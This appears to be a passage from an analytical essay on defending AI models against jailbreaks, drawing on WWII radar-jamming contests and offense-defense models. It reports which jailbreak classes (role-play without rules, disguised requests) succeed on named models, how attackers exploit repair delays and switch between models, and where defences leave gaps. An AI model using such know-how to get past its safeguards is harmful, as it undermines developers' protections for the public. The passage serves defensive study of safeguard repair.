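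Whether fast repair is enough depends on whether the layers of defence fail on different attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that none was best in every case, but that well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. Its attacks each used a single message, and its main comparison of defences used two old models, so a persistent attacker could do better against a current model.

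**Free copying.** The British had to build a jammer for each aircraft that carried one, whereas anyone can copy a jailbreak for free. Copying doesn't create new jailbreaks, but it makes each day without a repair worse than the last. Suppose one person uses a jailbreak on the first day and the number of users doubles daily. A repair after four days allows 15 person-days of use, while a repair after two days allows only three. Halving the repair time therefore prevents 80% of the use, which is a strong reason to repair quickly. Lohn's calculation leaves out both sharing between attackers and the benefit when a repair prompted by one attacker stops the others.

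Breaking the weakest leading model costs less than a hundredth of what it costs to break the strongest, and Timm and colleagues warn that people refused by one model could switch to another. If five equally capable models were each exposed for a third of the year at random times, at least one would be open to attack on 317 days. This would fall to 307 days if one developer halved its repair time, and to 245 if all five did. A developer that speeds up its repairs alone achieves much more if its model can do something dangerous that the others can't.

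Software developers often have to fix the same flaw twice. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that most incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel were discovered after 50 to 200 days. *P2Patch* (2026) identified gaps left by official fixes. Some of these gaps were still in the code in August 2026, though not all are exploitable. A jailbreaker may find such a gap sooner because he can test a variant in seconds. A quick patch that covers only the reported prompt can therefore shorten both $D$ and $T$.

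**Repairs that make the next search harder.** In the table's example, breaks fall from 14 in the first year to six in the second. Something similar has happened with an old class of jailbreak that asks the model to play a character without rules. In Luo and Han's tests, three such prompts succeeded on 95% to 100% of harmful requests to Vicuna, an early open-weight model. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, they succeeded on at most 1%, less often than the same requests did without a jailbreak. But another attack, which disguises the request, still worked on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. Developers had blocked one class of jailbreak without making the models secure, and a new model can also have weaknesses that its predecessor didn't.

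If AI doubles the speed of both search and repair, total exposure stays the same, but there are twice as many breaks, each half as long. Lohn similarly found that an equal speed-up doesn't change the odds that a single attack succeeds, but lets attackers make more attempts. Shorter breaks would help against projects that need weeks of access, unless AI shortens those projects too.

### What happens when both sides invest more

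Attackers and developers are also both spending more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that in many contests, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of software flaws shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds $x$ of them at random. The attacker can use only those the defender has missed, so on average he has

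$$x \times \frac{100-x}{100}$$

usable flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9. If each finds 50, he has 25. At 90 he is back to 9, and at 100 he has none. With little investment, the two sides mostly find different flaws, but eventually the defender has covered nearly everything.

The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion. A small defending army can't cover a whole border, so the attacker concentrates forces at a weak point. A much larger defending army can hold every point strongly.

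Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. Jailbreaks satisfy them only in part:

| Condition | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Full defence of one point stops attacks there | Often true of a known trick, but not if it looks like ordinary work |
| With enough investment, the defender can cover every point | Doubtful, since people can word requests in endless ways |
| With less investment, the attacker can exploit gaps | True |
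| Overall success depends on success at individual points | True |

Whether fast repair is enough depends mainly on how many of the possible attacks the repairs cover. Countless prompts may rely on only a few underlying techniques, and a developer could eventually learn to block nearly all of those. The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear, but developers release new AI models every few months, so it fits a single AI model over its lifetime better than the whole industry.

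Missile defence is their counterexample. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, 1% of the missiles get through. That is one missile in an attack of 100 and ten in an attack of 1,000, even though the defender fires ten times as many interceptors in the larger attack. Interceptors would get in each other's way before there were enough to form a wall around the ship. A classifier with a fixed miss rate also lets more attacks through when attackers make more attempts. But a better classifier protects against every attempt at once, so the developer can improve it instead of buying more, as the ship's defender must.

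Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender gains when both sides tend to find the same flaws, so developers have reason to run the automated searches attackers are likely to use. But their analysis has only one round of investment, so it offers little guidance on repair speed. They expected several rounds to produce the same pattern, though they hadn't studied this in depth.

More investment helps only the side that makes it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies that neglect cybersecurity, and it applies equally to a developer that leaves a public jailbreak unpatched. The later, safer stage also arrives at different times for different dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, so developers can't count on vaccines or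 other outside defences to limit the damage from a biological jailbreak. Finding nearly all the flaws isn't enough either if one successful attack can be catastrophic. In the software model, the attacker still has nine usable flaws when the defender has found 90%.

### Do wars between states tell us about anonymous users?

An air force fought a few known enemies, who could run out of aircraft, fuel or missiles. Germany lost to opponents who produced more bombers and crews. An AI developer can't exhaust jailbreakers in this way, because they can't run out of prompts and an unknown number of them are hidden among millions of honest customers.

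Deterrence also carries over poorly to AI jailbreaks. Brodie's answer to a weapon that no defence could reliably stop was to threaten retaliation, which requires knowing who attacked. He called the idea that the victim might not know "almost too preposterous to be worth answering". An AI developer may know only an attacker's email address and payment card, and the worst it can do by itself is close the account. Identity checks for the most capable models restore some deterrence, but only among the people who use those models.

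These differences rule out using the radar wars to predict who will win or how many weeks a safeguard will last. RAND's endorsement of the comparison doesn't change that, because its study concerned two armed forces. But the argument about breaks and exposure doesn't depend on who the opponents are, since it requires only a detecting side, an evading side that searches for gaps, and a delay before each repair.

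Fast repair is less likely to be enough for AI developers than it was for an air force, because jailbreaks can be copied for free, many people search for them, and attackers can choose among models. It is also easier to achieve, because developers can store conversations and release updates instantly. The wars help us identify what to measure, such as how long a bypass goes unnoticed, but the measurements have to come from AI.

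### Do the famous cases exaggerate reversals?

Historians write about Hamburg and Coventry because something dramatic happened there. On its worst night, over Nuremberg in March 1944, Bomber Command lost 95 of 795 aircraft, or 11.9%. At its average loss rate for night operations, it would have lost about 20. New devices probably changed the odds little on most nights, but a reader who knows only the famous raids would think they regularly transformed them.

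Whole-war figures correct this impression only partly, because they don't show what caused each loss. *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45* attributes 2,278 losses from July 1942 onwards to fighters and 1,345 to anti-aircraft guns. Another 2,072, more than a third of the total, have no known cause. We can't tell from these totals how much difference an ordinary change of frequency made.

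The dramatic cases are best used to learn how an advantage was gained or lost, not how often that happens. The X-Gerät filter shows how one missing fact can make a jammer fail, even if most jammers had no such problem. Some less dramatic cases are evidence against emphasizing speed. In Korea, for example, the Americans adapted slowly and still lost few bombers.

The AI record has a similar bias. Fable 5's repair is well documented because a government order took the model offline, and most known jailbreaks are known because someone chose to report or publish them. This selection can also hide long failures. Without the lost German pilot, for example, the SN-2 radar would probably have gone unidentified for even longer. Published repair times leave out jailbreaks that someone uses quietly and never reports, so they probably make developers look faster than they are.
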